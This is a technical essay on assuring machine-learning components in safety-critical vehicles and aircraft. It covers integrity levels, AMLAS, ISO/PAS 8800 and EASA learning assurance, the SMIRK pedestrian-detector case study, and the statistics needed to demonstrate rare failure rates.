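A1 is the safer choice of level for SMIRK, because needless braking creates a danger that nobody can stop. A carmaker might argue for level C, which includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. That reasonably describes a missed pedestrian, since the driver was always supposed to brake, but it does not fit needless braking. The software libraries under the detector can be Class I, but the trained network is Class II at best. It is Class II if the extra methods work and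 Class III if they don't, which has to be determined outside the classification.

A system that arguably belongs at level C can also be assigned to level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that predicts how leaking gas will spread and shows the result to operators. The paper assigns the model to level D because an independent, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. But ISO/IEC's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and this model could do that if operators trust a wrong prediction and react too late. The level matters because the ISO/IEC report's table allows a model to keep learning in service only at level D.

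Neither axis includes severity, so the scheme supplements integrity levels and cannot replace them. It is also only a technical report, so it sets no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will have three parts. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains worked examples, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on its committee draft on 11 April 2026. National bodies can still ask for substantial changes at this early stage, so a carmaker could use the draft to prepare but not to claim compliance. Aviation regulators are developing their own assurance levels for AI.

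### Putting numbers on the risk anyway

Some researchers think assessors should rely more on measurement and less on judgement. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) compares assessing a model to a home inspection, in which an expert tests a finished house without knowing how it was built. It proposes metrics for accuracy, fairness, privacy, resistance to attack and explainability that can be calculated from only the model and its data. These metrics would help a company that buys a model from a supplier who shares nothing else.

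However, such metrics do not measure risk as safety engineers define it. SMIRK's detector would get the same score on an empty road as in front of a line of vans. Piorkowski and colleagues ask that any summary score take account of context, but that context is most of what a hazard analysis has to supply. They also count more than 70 metrics for fairness alone, so an assessor could easily pick a flattering one.

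Probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers developed for reactors, starts from a possible accident and multiplies the probabilities of the steps leading to it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) extends the method to AI systems by tracing paths from a system's capabilities to harm in society. Assessors use reference scales to make their estimates and record the reasoning behind them.

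The method can also be applied to systematic failures. The detector always makes the same mistake with the same image, but the images it encounters on the road are more or less random, so a systematic failure has a rate, which is how often its triggering conditions occur. ISO/IEC describes this extension of hardware failure statistics to AI as relatively novel.

For SMIRK's needless braking, the chain might look like this, with invented figures:

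| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| A harmless object appears on a collision course | 0.1 per hour |
| The detector takes it for a person | 0.01 |
| The later checks let that mistake through | 0.5 |
| A vehicle is close behind | 0.05 |
| That vehicle hits the car | 0.2 |
| **Collisions** | **0.000005 per hour** |

A million cars, each driven for 300 hours, would have 1,500 such collisions a year. If the detector's true figure could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1, the number of collisions could be anywhere from 150 to 15,000. The carmaker can measure the traffic figures on real roads. It can also test the detector, but proving a very low rate takes a lot of testing. The chain also leaves out any object that nobody thought to include.

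A risk matrix hides this uncertainty in a single cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical matrices can reliably compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards, and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *MIL-STD-882E* permits exactly this. In its example of numerical levels, "occasional" means a probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and "remote" from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. Compare two critical hazards:

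- A 0.2% chance of losing $1 million is occasional, so the risk is Serious. The expected loss is $2,000.
- A 0.09% chance of losing $9 million is remote, so the risk is only Medium. The expected loss is $8,100.

The chain avoids that error and shows which estimate matters most. But a precise-looking result of 1,500 collisions could mislead a manager more than the word "remote" would, so the analysts should report the whole range. They should not use the chain to argue for less rigour than the software's degree of control requires, because the figure for the learned component is the weakest in the chain.

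The estimate is more useful for comparing designs. Suppose the carmaker adds a rear-facing radar that makes SMIRK brake gently when a vehicle is close behind, and this prevents nine in ten of the collisions. The range falls from 150–15,000 to 15–1,500, a tenfold improvement whatever the detector's true error rate. But SMIRK would also brake gently for a real pedestrian when a van is close behind, which moves some risk from the van driver to the pedestrian. The carmaker would have to justify that transfer of risk under the criterion it chose at the start.

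## Turning a safety requirement into evidence about data and models

A limit on collisions does not tell SMIRK's developers which images to collect or how many pedestrians the detector may miss. They have to work those out, and leave a record that lets an outsider check each step. AMLAS, the University of York method that the SMIRK team followed, divides this work into six stages. In its current version, set out by Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, each stage produces documents and one part of the safety argument:

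| Stage | Inputs | Activity | Main products | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the learned component | Decide which safety requirements the component must meet | Safety requirements for the component, in terms that suit any technology | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the stated conditions |
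| 2. Requirements | The products of stage 1 | Translate them into measurable performance and robustness, and validate the translation | Machine learning safety requirements; validation results | The measurable requirements preserve the intent of the original ones |
| 3. Data management | Machine learning safety requirements | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements; separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | The data is good enough to train and judge the model |
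| 4. Model learning | Development and internal test data | Train candidate models and choose one | The model; a log of decisions; internal test results | The developers chose sensibly, and the model passes their own tests |
| 5. Verification | The model; verification data | Test the model independently, and prove properties where possible | Verification results | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in development |
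| 6. Deployment | The model; the real hardware and system | Record assumptions, test the whole system and plan monitoring | Integration test results; a log of assumptions | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the system |

Teams return to earlier stages when a later one exposes a problem. However, AMLAS assumes that the system safety requirements it starts from are correct. If the hazard analysts overlooked the van behind SMIRK, work on the detector will not correct that omission. The method also focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and on models that stay fixed after training.

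### From braking to numbers

In stage 1, Borg and colleagues assigned both of SMIRK's hazards, missed pedestrians and needless braking, to the pedestrian recognition component, which includes the detector and the check for unfamiliar images. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, ask teams to consider other safeguards at this stage, since a redundant sensor can reduce what the learned component must achieve. They also ask teams to consider human weaknesses, such as the tendency to trust automation too much.

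In stage 2, the SMIRK team split the requirement to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" became a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. The "only if" became a requirement to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The team then wrote six performance requirements:

1. Identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy.
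2. Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
3. Produce false positives in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres.
4. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, miss a pedestrian within 80 metres no more than once.
5. Locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres.
6. Process at least ten images a second.

Under four robustness requirements, the component must perform in every situation within the permitted conditions, whatever a pedestrian's upright pose, size or appearance. Reviewers added size and appearance during a formal inspection of the requirements. Most of the numbers came from earlier research on pedestrian detection, so the reviewers could check that they were clear and plausible, but had no tolerable collision rate to compare them with.

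### Three people to learn from

AMLAS groups data requirements under four headings, and Borg and colleagues wrote 20 requirements for SMIRK under them:

- **Relevance:** each image must look like one from SMIRK's own camera in the permitted conditions.
- **Completeness:** the images must cover the full range of pedestrians, paces, viewing angles and distances.
- **Accuracy:** the box that labels a pedestrian must enclose the whole person and be at most 10% too large in any dimension.
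- **Balance:** the data must represent genders and ages fairly, and include images without pedestrians.

The team wrote scripts that ran 4,928 simulated scenes with a pedestrian and 100 with a simple shape, such as a cone. A camera on a parked virtual car recorded ten images a second. The simulator offered eight human figures, which the team divided among three data sets:

| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
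|---|---|---|
| Development | Casually dressed man, woman in business casual, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casually dressed woman, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, boy, male road worker | Cube, pyramid |

Using different pedestrian figures in each data set makes the tests harder, and therefore more informative, because the detector has to recognise people it never trained on. But it undermines the argument that the data is balanced. The team compared its figures with Swedish statistics and found that the mix was close to that of pedestrians killed by vehicles. Children made up 12.5% of the figures and 12% of the deaths, men 50% and 57%, and women 37.5% and 31%. Those percentages describe all three data sets together, whereas the detector was trained on two men, one woman and no children.

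The choice of statistic also affects which data count as representative. Children and young adults account for 12% of pedestrians killed but 27% of those involved in accidents. Data can only be representative of a particular population, so a team has to say which one it chose and why. Paterson and colleagues list the safety justification for the four headings among AMLAS's open questions.

Another gap is that the requirements call for data that includes stationary pedestrians, but the scripts list only speeds of 1 to 4 metres per second. SMIRK later braked for all three stationary pedestrians in its system tests, so the gap may be harmless in the simulator.

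### Training and internal testing

In stage 4, the team trained a model from scratch using YOLOv5s, a widely used design for detecting objects in images. The model gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score. The team set the threshold for a detection at 0.448, which kept false positives at the 0.1% limit on part of the development data.

On the internal test data, the rate was 0.42%. The detector had been trained to reject cylinders, but it mistook many cones and some spheres for people. With the check for unfamiliar images switched on, the rate fell to 0.012%, and the model passed.

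Real roads contain bins, bushes and animals, so a developer of a real car would have far more varied objects to learn from. In the simulator, an object appears only if somebody adds it to a script. Borg and colleagues say this especially limits what their examples of non-pedestrians can show.

### Verification and the requirements SMIRK missed

Engineers from a different company, who had not worked on the model, ran stage 5 on 208,884 new images. The table shows the four requirements that concern errors:

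| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

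The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, well within the limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but the last row does not support that conclusion. Requiring 99% of sequences to be good allows 1% to be bad, but the testers allowed 3% without explaining the change. They measured 2.3%.

Under the requirements as the team wrote them, the detector alone breaks the limit on false positives, and adding the check breaks the limit on repeated misses. Within 80 metres, the check removed 307 false positives and caused 2,762 additional misses, or about nine for every false positive removed. A carmaker might accept that trade-off, since needless braking is the hazard the driver cannot correct. It should make that decision openly, but the looser test limit makes the decision seem unnecessary.

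The first row also understates the share of pedestrians SMIRK detected, because Borg and colleagues divided correct detections by all images, including 5,880 without a pedestrian. A perfect detector would therefore score only 96.3%. With the check, SMIRK missed about 2% of the pedestrians in this range, rather than the nearly 6% that its score of 94.4% suggests.

The published results list errors separately for men, women and children. The only man in the verification data is the road worker, who accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. The check probably rejects him because nobody in the development data wore work clothes. The published counts imply that, with the check on, SMIRK misses him in 8% to 9% of images within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit. The overall miss rate is only 3.2% because SMIRK rarely misses the businesswoman or the boy at that distance.

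Borg and colleagues examined the results for children, whom they call the most troublesome group, and showed that SMIRK meets its targets for them. Children were the most troublesome group for the detector alone, which struggled to detect them at a distance. With the check added, the road worker became the bigger problem within 50 metres. This result conflicts with the requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, and road workers spend more time near traffic than most people.

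SMIRK also missed 226 of the 1,031 pedestrians who were partly outside the image, or 22%. The team expected this, because partly hidden people are known to be hard to detect, and recorded it in a log of erroneous behaviour. A pedestrian walking out of view is usually safe, but one who has just appeared at close range may be the most important to detect.

### Deployment, and what the case could not show

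For stage 6, the team tested all of SMIRK in the simulator. Testing every combination of pedestrian type, starting position, speed and angle would have taken 2,430 scenarios. They chose 25 that together include every pair of values, such as a child with a fast car, and added 13 with simple shapes. They then repeated the scenarios with small random changes.

In the main set, SMIRK began braking for all 25 pedestrians and for none of the shapes, but the car still hit two of them. One pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the collision. The other started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second when it hit them.

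Both tests count as passes because the criterion was that SMIRK starts braking. The case does not explain the second result. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the start, it would have been travelling at about 6 metres per second when it hit a person running at 3 metres per second. Either the brakes responded late or the radar recognised the collision course late, and an assessor would want to know which.

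The case contains evidence about two simulated sensors, of which the radar is the cruder. All pedestrians share one radar signature, and all shapes share another. The background barely changes apart from the clouds. The results therefore cannot show how SMIRK would behave on a real road, or even in another simulator. Borg and colleagues found in earlier work that similar tests can produce quite different results in different simulators.

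Experience after deployment can also reveal problems with the first stage. Paterson and colleagues describe an AMLAS safety case for software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In use, the software sometimes identified cancer correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, and its discovery prompted a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis.

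### Why a detection rate is not a rate of harm

Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that must obey stop signs to show how a team should turn a limit on harm into a required detection rate. The team first decides how many signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. It divides that number by the number of signs the car will pass over the same distance, which gives the permissible chance of missing any one sign. Finally, it considers how many images the car takes of each sign and how many detections the driving software needs. The resulting requirement is to detect the sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it.

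They do not publish the arithmetic, and the last step is the difficult one. Suppose the car may miss at most one stop sign in 50. It takes 40 images of each sign and stops if it detects the sign in at least half of them. If a detector misses the sign in 5% of images and these errors fall at random, the car will practically never miss a sign. Another detector may have the same 5% error rate because one sign in 20 stands behind a branch and it misses that sign in every image. With that detector, the car drives through 5% of stop signs, more than twice the limit.

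SMIRK's figures allow a test of which case is more realistic. The detector alone missed 210 of 152,186 pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, the expected number of five-image sequences with at least two misses would be about:

152,395 × 10 × (210 ÷ 152,186)² ≈ 3

The testers found 201. Because the misses came in runs, multiplying the miss rate for one image does not give the miss rate for one pedestrian. The check for unfamiliar images makes the problem worse. After it rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object, so one bad image can prevent braking altogether.

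False positives do not always mean needless braking either. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box is at least half the area they cover together. When SMIRK finds a distant child but draws the box badly, the testers count a false positive, even though braking would be right. Most of the 23 false positives that remained with the check on were of this kind.

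More is lost when developers combine several requirements in one score. In the stop-sign example, the car must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position and report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of images. The developers replace all three limits with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score summarises how well a detector finds objects, avoids false alarms and draws accurate boxes. A detector that finds 90% of signs, draws perfect boxes and never raises a false alarm would score 0.90. It would pass even though the original requirement was to find 95% of signs.

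The proposed validation would not catch this. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, says developers should show that any box that fails the score also violates the distance requirement. The safety argument needs the converse, that any box that violates the distance requirement also fails the score. The simplest remedy is to keep the original limits and test each one separately.

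### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers much the same topics as AMLAS for mass-produced vehicles. It extends the two automotive standards on malfunctions and functional insufficiencies, and relies on them for hazard analysis. ISO considers it impossible to write detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low residual risk for every use of AI, so each project must make its own safety argument.

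*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the document to software that estimates how much charge a battery holds. It first separates the parts that the malfunction standard, ISO 26262, still covers from the AI system and its models, which need the new approach. For SMIRK, ISO 26262 would still apply to the code for the four-second rule.

Developers repeat the lifecycle, from safety requirements through design, data and testing to operation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists problems found in operation as one source of new requirements. Developers must also tell the vehicle's safety team when a component fails a requirement or meets it only in some conditions, so SMIRK's developers would have to report the problem with the road worker. The vehicle team could then ask for training images of road workers,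 relax the check or keep SMIRK away from roadworks.

ISO/PAS 8800 goes further than AMLAS on data, because it requires a safety analysis of the data set itself. Developers look for shortcomings in the data, find their causes and ask which safety requirements they could violate. Hawkins, who also helped write AMLAS, gives an example that shows why this is necessary. His developers need to recognise British road signs but have about 52,000 images from Germany, covering 43 types of sign. They make several corrections:

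- They remove signs that do not exist in Britain. That does not supply any British signs that are missing, or show signs on the left side of the road, where British drivers mostly see them.
- They have too few images of some wildlife warnings, so they merge these into one type. The numbers are then balanced, but the merger is safe only if the car should respond to all the warnings in the same way.
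- They have too few images of heavy rain, so they generate some artificially. They check a random sample, since a detector could learn the peculiarities of artificial rain.

The developers also want images of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage. They grade each condition on three or four levels, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, that makes 74,304 cases, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations are impossible, but many of the rest would have one image or none.

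The hardest step, turning the vehicle's tolerable risk into error rates for the AI component, comes before the lifecycle begins. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already done this, and argues that the existing standards do not achieve it for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. The safety case for SMIRK, a much simpler Level 1 system, also lacks this derivation.

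### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA, the European aviation regulator, calls its approach learning assurance. Aircraft developers usually draw their process as a V that goes down from requirements to detailed design and back up through testing. EASA joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, developers define requirements, manage the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they convert the model into the version that will run on the aircraft's computer, verify that version, and check the data, the training and the original requirements again.

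The second V is needed because conversion changes the model. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, software stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on a small computer. The converted model may be less accurate, so developers must repeat their tests on the real hardware. SMIRK's evidence mostly belongs to the first V because the team never prepared the detector for a car's computer.

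Aviation's planned industry standard is narrower than AMLAS. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the August 2025 draft. The first issue covers only supervised models that do not learn in service, and it excludes aviation's two most demanding assurance levels, A and B, which apply where a failure could cause a crash or kill people on board. A function as dangerous as SMIRK's braking would therefore fall outside it. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026.

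The draft introduces the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers assess it as a single unit and apply conventional standards to the rest of the system. SMIRK crops and stretches the image before checking whether it is unfamiliar. The constituent would include this step, so assessors could examine it along with the model. Borg and colleagues tried three ways of preparing those images and found that the choice made a considerable difference.

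SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Paterson and colleagues instead distinguish safety claims from performance claims, because safety depends on the system and its surroundings. The two positions are closer than they sound, since the aviation draft still requires a hazard assessment of the aircraft's functions and sets the thresholds at system level. But performance can be used as a measure of safety only if the thresholds were derived from harm, and neither SMIRK nor the stop-sign example shows that derivation in full.

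EASA also funded a research project, MLEAP, on three questions that learning assurance depends on: whether data is complete and representative, whether a model will work on new data, and how robust it is. The answer to the first depends on how well developers describe the conditions of use. If they don't specify the type of aircraft, for example, a data set containing only helicopter flights could count as complete.

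The FAA's *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) assessed techniques for verifying AI in aircraft, including monitoring it in flight and planning for its failure. It found that engineers need better ways to manage uncertainty in models, and recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The work ended in September 2024, so it does not assess the later aviation draft, which is meant to fill most of the gaps the paper identifies.

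### What robustness tests and proofs can establish

A robustness test changes the input gradually and records where the model starts to fail. In Hawkins's example, developers add artificial haze to images of road signs. The chosen model scores above 0.90 until the haze reaches 0.5 on the developers' scale. This is useful for comparing models, but a driver needs to know what 0.5 means in metres of visibility. Hawkins does not say which of the four grades of fog in the requirements this matches. If "high" fog is thicker than 0.5, the model fails its robustness requirement, and the developers would have to improve it or keep the car out of such fog.

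Tests try particular amounts of haze. Formal verification can cover all the amounts in between by mathematical proof. The most common property is local robustness. For an image *x*, a model *f* and a limit ε, the verifier tries to prove that:

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ that differs from *x* by no more than ε

If the proof succeeds, no change of that size can alter the model's output for that image. The proof covers only that image, and the original output may be wrong. If SMIRK's detector misses the road worker in an image, a verifier could prove that it will still miss him after any pixel change within the limit. Small pixel changes may also have little in common with real changes on a road, such as a pedestrian turning round or opening an umbrella. Paterson and colleagues therefore prefer methods that model meaningful changes such as haze.

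Size is the other obstacle. The units in the hidden layers of SMIRK's detector apply one slope to positive inputs and another to negative ones. A verifier may have to consider both possibilities for each unit, so *n* units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Good verifiers rule out most cases without examining them, and in 2017 researchers at Stanford proved properties of collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. SMIRK's detector, however, has 191 layers and about 7.5 million weights. Borg and colleagues relied on testing because they considered formal methods too immature for a model that complex. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues found that the methods still do not scale to many networks used in industry.

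Faster verifiers would help collision avoidance more than pedestrian detection. The inputs to a collision-avoidance network are quantities such as height and speed, so engineers can write a rule like "never advise a descent towards an aircraft close below" and try to prove it for every height and speed in the permitted range. They can't write an equivalent rule for SMIRK's pedestrian detection without defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

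## How much testing supports a claim about rare failures

Since nobody can prove that SMIRK's detector will recognise every pedestrian, its developers test it on a sample of situations and infer how often it will fail in others. This works well for common failures, but for rare ones, showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as much testing.

### Three divided by the failure rate

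Take a system that fails with probability *p* in each trial, where a trial could be an hour of flight, a kilometre of road or one encounter with a pedestrian. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Testers want enough trials that a system this bad would almost certainly have failed at least once. If they accept a 5% chance of being fooled, they need:

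e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

ISO 21448 uses the same formula to decide how far a car must drive without hazardous behaviour, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains.

German crash statistics give a mean distance between collisions of 3.85 million km. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton of Bosch calculates that an automated car must drive about 11.6 million km without a collision before its maker can argue with 95% confidence that it does at least as well. A single collision would raise the distance to about 18.3 million km.

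The 95% confidence level means that a car no better than the target would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance that a car that passes is safe enough is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what people knew about the car beforehand. Cars that are safer than the target can also fail the test. A car twice as safe as the target passes only 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe passes 74% of the time.

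For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the limit of the strictest industrial integrity level, the formula gives three billion hours of testing, or about 342,000 years. A thousand machines running day and night would need 342 years. Lab Manager quotes George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that machine learning developers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while safety engineers would like an error rate of one in a billion.

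SMIRK's targets are far less strict, but it also has little evidence to support them. At ten images a second, its 208,884 verification images amount to less than six hours of driving. The illustrative estimate was that needless braking would cause five collisions per million hours, and confirming that rate would take 600,000 hours of driving without such a collision.

Some systems must be so reliable that no feasible period of failure-free operation could demonstrate it on its own. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, set out this limit in 1993, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues summarise it in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in a 2016 report for RAND. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million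 miles without a death to show that it was no worse.

Showing a modest improvement takes much more driving. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would need about five billion miles to demonstrate it, and would have about 43 fatal crashes over that distance. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

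### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation assumes that every trial is independent. SMIRK's missed detections came in runs, so testers learn much less from a thousand images of one pedestrian than from one image each of a thousand pedestrians. Similarly, a car that drives the same sunny road every day is mostly repeating one test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts that successive miles are independent. Oddly, a few failures in the record can then allow confidence in the car to grow to certainty, presumably because a long record without any failures could be one lucky success repeated many times.

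The tests must also match the conditions of use. Daytime tests, however many, support only a claim about the daytime failure rate. The stopping rule in ISO 21448 therefore depends on an argument that the test route covers the relevant scenarios, including hazardous ones that nobody has thought of.

Finally, the system must stay the same throughout the test. A carmaker with 100 test cars that each cover 100,000 km a year would need about 14 months to drive 11.6 million km. Suppose that after ten months the developers find that the detector misses road workers, and they retrain it. Retraining may have fixed that problem but created another, so strictly the 8.3 million km driven with the old version no longer count, and the test has to start again. If the carmaker updates its software every three months, it will never reach 11.6 million km on a single version.

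### Starting from a prior belief

Zhao and colleagues try to reduce the test mileage needed by using what assessors already know. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. When failures are very rare, there is little evidence, so the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and few people could justify a complete set of them.

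Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor might say only, "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers", which means no more than about one death per nine billion miles. The method then considers every set of starting probabilities that fits this statement and uses the least favourable one. For a record without deaths, the least favourable set puts the 90% at exactly 100 times safer. It puts the other 10% only just above the human death rate, where the car would be unacceptable but hardest to catch out. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is:

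confidence = 0.9e^(−*εn*) ÷ (0.9e^(−*εn*) + 0.1e^(−*pn*))

Here *p* is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and *ε* is a hundredth of that. Confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the car needs 476 million miles to reach 95%.

The reduction in test miles comes almost entirely from the starting belief. Those 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, so anyone relying on the result should mainly examine the basis for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods because it contains no learned component. It could also come from the track record of similar systems. These are reasonable grounds for a machine with many predecessors, but a car whose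 perception is entirely learned has few predecessors.

The method also requires more testing than the classical calculation when the initial belief turns out to be wrong. Suppose the fleet has 43 fatal crashes. Supporting a claim that its fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers takes about five billion miles under the classical calculation and 79 billion under the conservative one. Deaths at close to the human rate contradict the belief that the car is 100 times safer, so that belief no longer reduces the number of miles needed.

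Even a small doubt can dominate the risk. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one every hundred flights. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model accepts this risk:

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³, or one accident in 1,000 flights

With the same figures, 1,000 flights without an accident would almost rule out the bad group and reduce the risk to about 1.5 in ten million. But if the bad models had an accident only once in 100,000 flights, those 1,000 flights would barely reduce the doubt. Early operation is therefore much more likely to expose a very unsafe system than a moderately unsafe one.

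Zhao and colleagues also work out how much of the old evidence still counts after an update. In their example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no testing of its own. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than A needed from scratch because A's assessment relied on a strong belief that A was 100 times safer than human drivers, while B's relies on the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

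### Getting more out of each test

An operational profile lists how often each condition occurs in use. Testers can examine each condition separately and weight the results by these frequencies, just as they would combine a detector's day and night miss rates into an overall rate.

If one pedestrian encounter in 100 happens in low sun, SMIRK's testers would need 300,000 ordinary encounters to see 3,000 in low sun. They could stage the 3,000 instead. If SMIRK passes them all, its failure rate in low sun is at most one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, so failures in low sun add at most one per 100,000 encounters to the overall rate.

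The saving applies only to the rare condition. Testers would still need about 300,000 ordinary encounters to show an equally small contribution from ordinary conditions. The method therefore helps most when engineers have good reason to think that failures are concentrated in a few known conditions. The result also depends on the weights. If low sun accounts for three encounters in 100 instead of one, its contribution triples. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) treats estimating the profile accurately as an open problem.

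**Extrapolating from near misses.** Collisions are rare, but close calls are common enough to count. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the far ends of distributions, and engineers can use it to estimate how often something will happen that they have hardly ever seen. The following table uses invented figures for how much room a car had left when it stopped for a pedestrian:

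| Distance left | Times in 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 metres | 1,000 |
| Less than 3 metres | 100 |
| Less than 2 metres | 10 |
| None (a collision) | 0.1, by extrapolation |

Each metre divides the count by ten, so the estimate is one collision per million encounters. Direct testing would need three million encounters without a collision to support that rate. But if the count fell only fivefold for each of the last two metres, which the data could not rule out, the estimate would be four times as high, at one in 250,000.

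A more serious problem is that the method assumes collisions are worse versions of near misses. This assumption is plausible for late braking, but it fails when SMIRK rejects the image of a road worker and never brakes, because there may be no near misses before that collision. Burton therefore says that engineers need other evidence to confirm the assumptions behind such estimates.

Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If simulated miles counted in full, 10 billion without a death would support a claim that the car's death rate is 36 times lower than that of human drivers. But they count in full only if the simulated car fails wherever the real one would. For example, if simulated pedestrians never carry umbrellas, running more simulated miles won't reveal failures that umbrellas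 cause.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* points out that testers may tolerate simulated failures that would never happen on a road, but a hazard that the simulator misses could be catastrophic. Burton recommends simulation for cases that are rare or too dangerous to stage, and road tests for frequent problems and those that appear only when all the parts work together. Designers can also add an independent backup, so that testers don't have to demonstrate such a low failure rate for any single part.

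### When the test results are themselves in doubt

All these calculations assume that testers know which trials failed. But testers judge a learned component against labels that may be wrong, using images that may not be representative. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) present a method for evaluating safety requirements that accounts for uncertainty in the evidence. In an invented example, a component passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a success rate of 99.5% against a target of 98%. Chance alone could shift that figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but wrong labels or unrepresentative images could shift it further.

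The method uses subjective logic, which divides a judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, calculate the three from *r* passes and *s* failures:

- belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

With 40,000 tests, the uncertainty is only 0.00005. The next step is to discount the result by how far people trust the evidence. In a simple version, analysts multiply belief and disbelief by the trust and add whatever is left over to the uncertainty. The new estimate is the belief plus half the uncertainty. If the analysts put their trust in the data at 98.5%, the estimate in the example falls from 99.5% to 98.8%:

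0.985 × 0.99495 + 0.5 × 0.015 ≈ 0.988

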